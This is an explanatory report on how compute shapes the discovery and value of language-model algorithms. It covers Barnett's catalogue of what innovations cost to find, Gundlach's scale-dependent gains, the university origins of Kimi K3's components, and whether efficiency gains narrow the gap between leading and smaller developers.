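Inception released Mercury 2, a diffusion model that reasons before it answers, in February 2026. According to company figures reported in The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, it wrote 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and took 1.7 seconds to complete an answer. Gemini 3 Flash took 14.4 seconds and Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning switched on, took 23.4 seconds. Inception described Mercury 2's quality as comparable to other models built for speed. The times also depend on each company's hardware and on how much each model writes, so they don't isolate the effect of diffusion.

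ARC Prize has since tested a successor, Mercury 3 Preview. Its table doesn't list architectures, but if Mercury 3 is a diffusion model like its predecessor, the results give an outside measure of quality, in per cent:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | October 2026 | 88.5 | 61.8 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |
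| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

On the two sets of puzzles, Mercury 3 did about as well as Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It scored below 1% in the interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3, as did several ordinary models.

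## Whether results from small experiments hold at large scale

A group with a few GPUs can invent a method and test it on a small model, but it usually can't find out how the method would perform in a leading one. Many methods now in use came out of experiments that needed little compute. But the most valuable one, the transformer, shows only a fraction of its advantage in very small models, and small tests can also rank competing designs wrongly.

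### What known methods cost to discover

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drew his 36 innovations from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models on which these two build. For each one he went back to the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute for every model trained in that paper, and added up the results. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, some of his estimates translate into these times:

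| Method | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into common pieces | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 5 hours |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 10 hours |
| The transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 23 hours |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise vectors | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 3 days |
| Grouped-query attention, which shares keys and values between heads | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 46 days |
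| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 years |
| MLA, which compresses the key-value cache | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 10 years |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 25 years |

About half of the 36 took no more compute than training GPT-2. These include the nine that needed a negligible amount, though work on one of the nine, PTD-P (a way to divide training among GPUs), briefly used machines as fast as about 1,500 A100s combined.

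Barnett also found that about half of the innovations used hardware no faster than eight H100s. This figure is less certain, because his list gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, of which 13 were within that limit. Of the other 13 innovations, whose hardware is unknown, ten took more than 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak would need over a month for that much computation, and over a year for the six largest.

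Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware rose 2.1-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took at least 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would keep four A100s busy for more than four years. If the trend continued, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

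Part of this growth may reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. A company with thousands of GPUs has little reason to design the smallest experiment that would answer a question. Barnett therefore warns that his figures don't show the minimum compute these discoveries required.

However, the figures underestimate how much compute researchers actually used. They include the experiments in the published paper but not failed ideas, early trials or the earlier research the paper built on. They also mostly omit later tests at larger scale. One exception is fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. The original study used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's later test of it used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The catalogue also excludes post-training methods and anything that companies kept secret.

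Barnett wanted to find out whether governments could slow the development of dangerous AI by capping the compute available to researchers. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, since even a limit of eight H100s would have permitted about half of these innovations. For the same reason, he doubts that American export controls on chips will slow it much in rival countries. Researchers under a cap might also turn to methods that take less compute to develop. He adds, however, that limits near the levels he projects for 2028 could slow progress, because typical experiments would exceed them by then.

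### Many small gains and one large one

The resources needed to discover a method don't indicate how useful it is. In an influential 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

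They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss:

| Modern choice | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising vectors before each operation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
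| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Even these modest gains overlap. If they multiplied, a transformer with four older components would have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

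All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Estimates from other studies add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways to split text into tokens. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain the team set out to explain.

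### Why a gain can grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a series of sizes to see whether the gains changed. In both cases the loss fell towards a floor of about 1.9, and the part above the floor followed a power law:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The LSTM has the smaller constant in front, which helps it when compute C is very low. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. With these rounded constants, the curves give:

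| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer, loss above the floor | LSTM, loss above the floor | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 10^16 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 10^19 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 49 |
| 10^22 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 340 |

The last column is the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM trained with the same amount of compute. At 10^13 FLOP, which an A100 can perform in a tenth of a second, the curves meet and the transformer appears to offer no advantage. At 10^22 FLOP, it is clearly the better choice. Only the second row lies in the range of the experiments, so the others illustrate the principle and aren't measurements.

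The size of the effect follows from the two exponents. Setting the losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute shows that the gain grows in proportion to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. This is roughly what the team found for the changes made to the transformer since 2017, whose older version had an exponent of 0.089. A small test can measure such a gain well, provided that the comparison is fair.

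The transformer's measured advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 to 29 as the team lowered the target loss. The extrapolated advantage is about 77 at the scale of 2017 models and about 350 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the study uses for 2023. The gain from switching from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data also grows with scale. By the study's formula, it rises from a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP to 3.7 at the 2023 level. Multiplying the two 2023 factors by 2.6 for everything else gives about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

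These large figures come from experiments on very small models. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million, and all were trained on texts of 128 tokens. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, or seven minutes on four A100s, so the 2023 estimate extends the curve by a factor of 65,000. The total gain would be a factor of 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and about 36,000 if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The evidence that the slopes differ is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

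Gains from other methods may also grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this happened with mixture-of-experts models, with gains reaching sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant factor of two. Forethought also cites research in which filtering the training text helped with little compute but stopped helping with enough of it. The evidence is thin for the largest models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the possibility that algorithms improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but it had too little data to test this.

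Scale-dependent gains also make it hard to state a single rate of progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained a larger mixture-of-experts model every year without changing the design, efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM. If mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, there would be no improvement relative to those transformers.

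### Cheap to find, expensive to use

Barnett's results and those of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible, as the transformer shows. Its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP for their published experiments, all of which ran on one machine with eight GPUs. The design already had a large advantage at that scale, so they could see it was better without training a model at the scale of 2023. Most of its value appeared later, when companies trained transformers with hundreds or thousands of times more compute.

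This route to discovery works only if a method is already ahead in small tests. Two curves could also cross at 10^21 or 10^23 FLOP, and a university group would then see the method that is better at large scale do worse in its tests and probably abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but give no example. Barnett's catalogue can't show how common this is, because it includes only methods that somebody published and used in a large model.

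A cap on research hardware might still allow many discoveries, as Barnett argues, but a cap on the largest training runs would prevent developers from getting much of the benefit from them. Forethought argues that a cap on training runs would remain effective for longer than earlier estimates implied. Those estimates were based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold every year, regardless of model size. If much of that fall came from making models larger, efficiency at a fixed size improves more slowly.

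Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress has favoured large models but question what this implies. They illustrate the pessimistic reading with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 achieves nothing until compute grows as well. In such a world, researchers short of compute would soon run out of useful discoveries.

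But developers may have found methods that suit large models because those were the methods they were looking for. While compute was growing several-fold a year, companies had little reason to search for the best use of a small training run, and they would have had trouble proving that a method meant for a future compute shortage worked. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that research could turn towards methods that make better use of small runs if a shortage lasted. Academic laboratories already pursue such methods to some extent.

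The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for this reply. Its entrants cut training time 15-fold in less than a year, about twice the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found from all the post-LSTM changes they tested. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the time to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They cite a small-scale rate of only 1.5-fold a year from Gundlach's team, which tested a handful of standard components and didn't look for the best possible small model.

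The speedrun is still a limited test of the idea, because it shows only that people can reach an old level of performance with much less compute. It doesn't address the harder question of whether directed research could give a small training run the abilities of a much larger one.

### Small tests that rank designs wrongly

Researchers doubted small comparisons long before these studies. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google re-tested many published modifications of the transformer in one set-up. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and those that did were mostly minor changes or had been developed in the same software used for the re-test. Yi Tay and colleagues, also at Google, then trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best architecture could change with size.

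Rankings can reverse over a much narrower range of scales. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to train a model on a limited collection of text. On text derived from Wikipedia, a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss after 36 passes than after 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave the lower loss, by 0.139.

Even at a fixed model size, which method ranks best can depend on the measure. *ArchSpace* (2026) compared training recipes for models with 1 billion parameters. Every recipe ended within 1% of the lowest loss, but the recipe with the lowest loss didn't have the best benchmark score. In the optimiser re-tests, rankings also changed with the amount of training text.

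A small experiment may also detect no difference between architectures. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, considers a typical academic comparison, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which would take four A100s about 19 days. The Mamba-3 paper tests its largest models at nearly this scale. When Allen-Zhu carefully tuned every model in earlier experiments at this scale, most differences between architectures became indistinguishable from noise.

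To find out whether the designs were really equal, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models at Meta, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens each. One run at the largest size took about 40,000 hours on H200 GPUs and cost roughly $100,000. Some of the models included Canon layers, Allen-Zhu's own invention, which let a transformer pass information between neighbouring tokens without using attention. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector h_t a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

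h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3)

where training sets the weights w separately for each position in the vector. These layers add less than 0.2% to a transformer's parameters.

The benefit of Canon layers was generally not visible in the small comparison. In the large ones, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best one without them, at every combination of size and training length. At 8 billion parameters, the modified model reached the ordinary model's best MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. The modified model also used a different position encoding, so this gain is the combined effect of both changes.

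The large runs also cast doubt on Gated DeltaNet's apparent advantage over a simpler linear-attention model. Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule to overwrite old values in its memory, and it scored higher at every size. But after Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to both models, they scored within 0.3 points of each other. The delta rule may therefore have helped on these benchmarks mainly by mixing neighbouring tokens, which the much simpler Canon layers can do as well.

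The small and large experiments differed in data as well as scale. The larger runs used text that a language model had partly rewritten, which makes facts easier to learn, so better data could account for some of the clearer differences.

Allen-Zhu's remedy is to test small models on artificial tasks, each designed to isolate one skill. Canon layers had already shown their advantage on such tasks in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. This is encouraging for university groups, although the evidence comes from the person who invented both the layers and the tests. The result suggests that a small experiment can predict a large one better when it measures a specific ability than when it only repeats a standard benchmark on a weaker model.

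Ordinary benchmarks can miss some reasoning abilities even in expensive runs. In one test, a model reads the birth years of three people, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and has to give Bob's birth year without writing out any reasoning. None of the 64 models reliably beat the one-third accuracy of guessing among the three years, although the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% when the text contained only the birth years and these statements. A $100,000 run was therefore too small to show which architecture is better at this kind of reasoning.

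### Faults that appear after pre-training

Even a large pre-training experiment can support the wrong design choice. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team designed a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion active per token. Two of the changes the team tried looked harmless in pre-training but caused problems later.

The first concerned position encoding. The model is a hybrid, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and the team tried leaving position encoding out of the attention layers. This made little difference during pre-training, but after post-training the version without it was much more likely to generate text without stopping, so the team kept the encoding. Moonshot had made the opposite choice in Kimi Linear, where leaving it out improved long-text scores. The two hybrids differ in other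 ways, so neither result shows which choice is better in general.

The team's other discarded change was meant to reduce memory traffic. The model carries four parallel versions of the vectors that pass between layers, and each layer combines all four. In trained models two of them usually dominated, so the team tried having each layer read only those two. Pre-training loss and benchmark scores hardly changed, but quality clearly fell after post-training. The team wrote in its report that pre-training measurements alone "would have led to the wrong decision".

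Loss and benchmarks also disagreed during pre-training itself. The model looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table and adds the stored vectors to its own, an idea related to the lookup tables in recent speedrun records. As the team enlarged the table, the results were:

| Table size relative to the ordinary vocabulary | Loss | MMLU | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 62.8% | 32.5% | 59.2% |
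| 20 times | 1.553 | 64.1% | 37.4% | 65.1% |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 64.7% | 37.3% | 64.0% |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 64.7% | 37.0% | 63.1% |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 64.9% | 35.3% | 63.0% |

The loss kept falling as the table grew, but the mathematics scores were highest with the smallest table. A compute-equivalent gain based on loss would have ranked the largest table first. Scores on Chinese-language exams kept rising, so the extra entries did help, but on a narrower range of tasks than the loss suggested.

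In another case, the change in loss understated the improvement on benchmarks. When the team let the model vary how it combined the four parallel vectors depending on the text, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the average score over nine benchmarks rose by 2 points. The earlier step of widening one vector to four had lowered the loss ten times as much and raised the average by 1.6 points.

Few universities could run tests like these. Many of the tests used models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 to 560 billion tokens. One run on 560 billion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP, or eight months on four A100s. Detecting the two hidden faults also required post-training.

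The team found ways to learn about large runs from smaller ones. Very large models sometimes become unstable during training, with sudden jumps in the loss. The team caused the same instability in medium-sized models by raising the learning rate to four times its best value. The previous design failed frequently under this test while the new one remained stable, and the full-size run later finished without any jumps. The team also used small models to predict the best batch size, and checked the prediction on a model with 0.9 billion active parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. Doubling the old batch size to the predicted value lowered the loss by 0.007, and increasing it further raised the loss slightly.

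## How university ideas reach leading models, and who gains

A university idea usually reaches a leading model only after a company has tested it at scale, adapted it and paid for the training run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good model to examine because the company published the weights, much of the code and a technical report. K3 contains a layer with a long academic history and an optimiser that came from a hobby contest.

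### The parts of Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot AI launched K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59, and the next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, 51. Moonshot also acknowledges in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trails the two closed models overall.

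The main parts of K3 came from different places. The technical analysis in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces several of them:

| Part of K3 | Origin | What Moonshot added |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention, in 69 of 93 layers | Universities, later MIT with Nvidia | Separate decay factors for each column of the memory, and a limit on decay |
| MLA, the ordinary attention in the other 24 layers | DeepSeek, a company | An output gate, and no position encoding |
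| Muon optimiser | An independent researcher, with ideas from MIT | A limit on attention scores (in K2), and separate updates for each attention head |
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot | The whole method |
| Mixture of experts | Universities in 1991, later Google, DeepSeek and Nvidia | A new activation function, and a new way to spread tokens among experts |
| 4-bit weights in the MXFP4 format | Industry standard | Simulated rounding from the fine-tuning stage onwards |

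Whether an idea in leading models came from a university depends on how far back one traces it. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but the attention mechanism it uses came from work at the University of Montreal in 2014.

The delta rule took five years to get from DeltaNet to K3. Yang, Wang and colleagues at MIT, Soochow University in China and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab made it practical for large models in 2024. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* introduced their efficient way to train models that use it.

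Moonshot's limit on decay is typical of what a company adds. The software processes text in chunks, and within each chunk it divides by the accumulated decay. If the decay is strong, the divisor is so close to zero that the result is too large for the number format. Moonshot's earlier version avoided this with a slower calculation. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the technical report, explains that now no column of the memory may shrink by more than a factor of e^5, or about 150, per token. Over 16 tokens the result then stays below e^80 ≈ 6 × 10^34, while the 16-bit format goes up to about 3 × 10^38, so the GPU can use its fast matrix multiplication throughout.

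Muon reached leading models much faster. Moonshot released Kimi K2, which it trained with Muon, nine months after the optimiser's first speedrun record. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, countered instability in training by adding a step that shrinks the query and key weights when attention scores grow too large. They then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. NVIDIA names GLM-5 as another model trained with Muon and now supports the optimiser in its training software.

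Other parts of K3 draw little on recent university work. In a standard transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes each layer's contribution. Attention Residuals, for example, replaces this total with a mix of the outputs of earlier groups of layers, weighted differently for each layer. In Moonshot's tests, this matched a standard model while using 20% less training compute.

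K3's expert layers use LatentMoE, which shortens the vectors sent to the experts from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. This lets K3 use 16 experts per token, up from eight in K2, without sending more data between GPUs. A group with one machine would hardly notice the problem of moving this data, and would have no way to test the solution.

Moonshot reports that changes to the architecture, training and data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2. The published figures don't show how much of this came from university ideas. K2 already used Muon, so the 2.5-fold gain excludes whatever Moonshot had saved by switching from AdamW. A 20% saving in compute is a 1.25-fold gain, which would leave a factor of 2 for Kimi Delta Attention, the sparser expert layers, the refinement of Muon and better data if the gains multiplied, though they often don't.

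Alibaba's Qwen team ran a cleaner test of Gated DeltaNet, an academic contribution. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares three 25-billion-parameter models, each trained on 480 billion tokens. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% over nine benchmarks. Limiting attention in three quarters of the layers to the latest 128 tokens raised the average to 51.2%, and using Gated DeltaNet in those layers instead raised it to 53.8%.

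The finished Qwen model used about a ninth of its predecessor's training compute, yet beat it on eight of 14 benchmarks and came within 2.6 points on the others. Gated DeltaNet accounts for only part of that saving, because Alibaba's own inventions and the switch to Muon also contributed.

Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can make such a table for Claude, GPT or Gemini, because these companies don't publish their designs in enough detail. It is therefore unclear whether their models contain more or less university work than K3.

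### People move with the ideas

Several people behind these methods have also worked on Moonshot's models. Yu Zhang, who co-wrote the 2024 DeltaNet paper while at Soochow University, is the first author of *Kimi Linear*, which introduced Kimi Delta Attention. Jiacheng You co-wrote both *Kimi Linear* and *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Zhiyuan Li contributed to an open-source library for linear attention and now works at Moonshot.

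Songlin Yang led the DeltaNet work as a PhD student at MIT and later co-wrote the Kimi Linear report. Yang (2024) lists a summer 2024 internship at Nvidia on her CV. Gated DeltaNet, which she developed with Nvidia researchers, appeared that December, so the work already had some company support at the academic stage.

Keller Jordan, Muon's main developer, is now at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). OpenAI may well use Muon or a successor, but his job there isn't evidence that it does.

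K3 was also chosen as an example because the ideas in it succeeded. Researchers have tried for ten years to replace Adam, and in the same article the mathematician Michael Crawshaw calls the results a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Nobody can tell from the parts of a finished model how many university ideas companies tested and rejected, or never tested.

Some of the benefit returns to universities. *Complex KDA* (2026) analyses and extends Moonshot's attention layer, and its European research team used public supercomputers in Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Moonshot and its staff also released six software packages from the K3 project under permissive licences, though the model weights have a stricter licence.

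The model itself is harder for academics to use. At 4.25 bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights take about 1.5 TB. The actual size is somewhat larger because the attention layers and several other parts stay at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis notes. K3 fit on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, but not on one with eight B200s, which have less memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve it. A good academic set-up of four 80 GB GPUs has 320 GB of memory.

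A group with that hardware can pay for access to K3 over the internet, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That access doesn't let it examine the model's internal vectors, or compress the weights and measure the result. Fully fine-tuning K3 at the usual 16 bytes per parameter would take 45 TB of memory, or 560 such GPUs.

### Complete models from universities and nonprofits

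A few organisations outside the large companies have trained models from scratch and released the data and code as well as the weights. Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Ai2 reported that this version performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which had trained on about six times as much text.

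Marin, an open project led from Stanford, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12.7 trillion tokens in 2025, using chips that Google provided through a research programme. Before any chat training, the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 benchmarks. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on up to 4,096 GPUs. It rivalled other open-weight models mainly on multilingual tests.

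The largest such model in 2026 came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, unrelated to Kimi K2 despite the name. The flagship has 375 billion parameters, about 24 billion of them active per token, and trained on 17 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, these runs compare as follows, with Kimi K2 included as a company model:

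| Model | Developer | Compute (FLOP) | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | Stanford and partners | 6 × 10^23 | 40 years |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 80 years |
| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI | 2.4 × 10^24 | 160 years |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 3.0 × 10^24 | 200 years |
| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich, EPFL | 6.7 × 10^24 | 450 years |

Training Apertus took about twice as much compute as training Kimi K2, but Apertus is a much weaker model, so access to a large machine was evidently not enough to match Moonshot, Kimi K2's developer. Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, which takes a lot of compute, and its developers left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training.

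K2-Horizon did better. Its developers compared the flagship with four other open-weight models from about the same time, including GLM-5.2, and it came first or second on most tests of programming and agentic work. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, which tests the use of software tools. On the same test, Moonshot AI reports 76.5 for Kimi K3 and 77.9 for Claude Fable 5. MBZUAI's comparison did not include K3. The flagship was weakest on expert-level science questions.

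The flagship has a conservative design, trained with AdamW instead of Muon and using ordinary attention in every layer instead of linear attention. A developer can therefore build a competitive open model without the two academic contributions that make K3 interesting, although training the model or processing long texts may cost more.

MBZUAI developed new components but used them only in smaller models. One of them, mixture-of-value attention, selects 4 of 64 small networks to compute each token's value vector. The 36-billion-parameter model that uses it has a seventh of the active parameters of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, and trailed that model by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks during pre-training. Ordinary expert layers also reduce the number of active parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new component.

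Training the flagship took operational skill as well as hardware. Its loss jumped so often that the team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pre-training. At one point the software restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times, and training moved on only after an engineer chose an earlier one. Kimi K2 and Qwen3.8-Next, both trained with Muon, had no such jumps, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the optimiser. A university training such a model needs staff who can handle this kind of trouble at any hour for months.

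The team trained on machines with eight H200s each. If those chips sustained 40% of their peak speed, training the flagship model would have taken 1,000 of them about 70 days. By the 6ND rule, training all six models took roughly 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total. This estimate excludes the compute used to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text.

MBZUAI is not a typical university. The National's *UAE's MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025) reports that MBZUAI built an earlier model with G42, a large technology group in Abu Dhabi. K2-Horizon is good evidence that an academic institution with company-scale resources can train a strong model, but it is little guide to what a group with four GPUs could do.

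### Companies short of chips

People often cite DeepSeek and Moonshot as proof that clever methods can make up for scarce hardware. American export rules limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with those rules. Its engineers responded with 8-bit training, a compressed key-value cache and code that ran much of the communication between chips at the same time as computation.

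The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training cluster of 2,048 GPUs, about 500 times as many as a typical academic has. The final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, not counting earlier experiments.

Moonshot probably needed more compute. If K3 had trained on only as much text as K2, training would have taken about 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or roughly 4,700 H800s running for two months at 40% of peak speed. Serving the model also takes chips, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after the launch for lack of compute, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

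These companies had fewer chips than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, while Anthropic probably had more than 1 million by then. DeepSeek's cluster was about 0.5% of OpenAI's 2024 total. This figure exaggerates the difference in training capacity because it compares one training cluster with all of a company's chips, many of which were serving users.

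The success of DeepSeek and Moonshot is strong evidence that a developer can get close to the leaders with far fewer chips. But a university group often can't run even one experiment at the scale where the two companies chose their designs.

### Does efficiency narrow the gap?

*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* ends with the view that all developers benefit when labs with limited compute publish their inventions. That is probably true, but they needn't benefit equally. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two consequences of cheaper training:

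- The access effect: more organisations can afford to reach a given level of performance.
- The performance effect: every organisation can reach a higher level with the budget it already has.

Suppose a university can afford a run of 10^21 FLOP and a company one of 10^25, and both adopt a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2.5. The university can now train a model that used to take 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and the company can train one that used to take 2.5 × 10^25. The company still has 10,000 times as much effective compute. If the gain grows with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, the ratio increases. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors will tend to reach new capabilities first, while others reach existing ones more cheaply.

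Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, accept that some companies can expand much faster than everyone else but expect their advantage to fade. Because loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, a developer near the lowest achievable loss gains little from another tenfold increase in compute, while one further behind can still gain a lot.

The corrected Chinchilla formula illustrates this. Take a small developer that trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and a leader with 100 times the compute, both following the Chinchilla rule of thumb. Then let the effective compute of both grow equally:

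| Growth in effective compute | Small developer, loss above the floor | Leader, loss above the floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 100-fold | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The leader keeps a 100-fold advantage in compute throughout, but the difference in loss shrinks to a fifth of its original size. The leader's excess loss is still less than half the small developer's in every row, so the two papers can both be right about the numbers while disagreeing about which comparison matters.

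Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that differences in loss are a reasonable guide to differences in ability. For long tasks, the ratio may matter more than the difference. Suppose one model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps and another in 0.5%. They are almost equally good on a single step, but on a task with 100 steps, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 61%. With 500 steps, the rates are 0.7% and 8%.

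The convergence argument also assumes that developers keep training models to predict the same kind of text. Leading companies now spend much of their effort on reinforcement learning, where they can keep adding harder tasks. The Qwen team found that benchmark scores can rise with hardly any change in loss.

Recent measures of how far open-weight models trail closed ones offer a partial test. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated the lag from Artificial Analysis scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity that October.

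The access effect is strong, since anyone with suitable hardware can download models with abilities that only a few companies had a few months before. The evidence for convergence is weaker. Epoch AI, using a different index, had already put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, so there is no sign that it shrank over the following year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's prediction is about the long run, so one year can't refute it. Also, the difference in ability can grow while the lag in months stays constant, if the leaders are improving faster.

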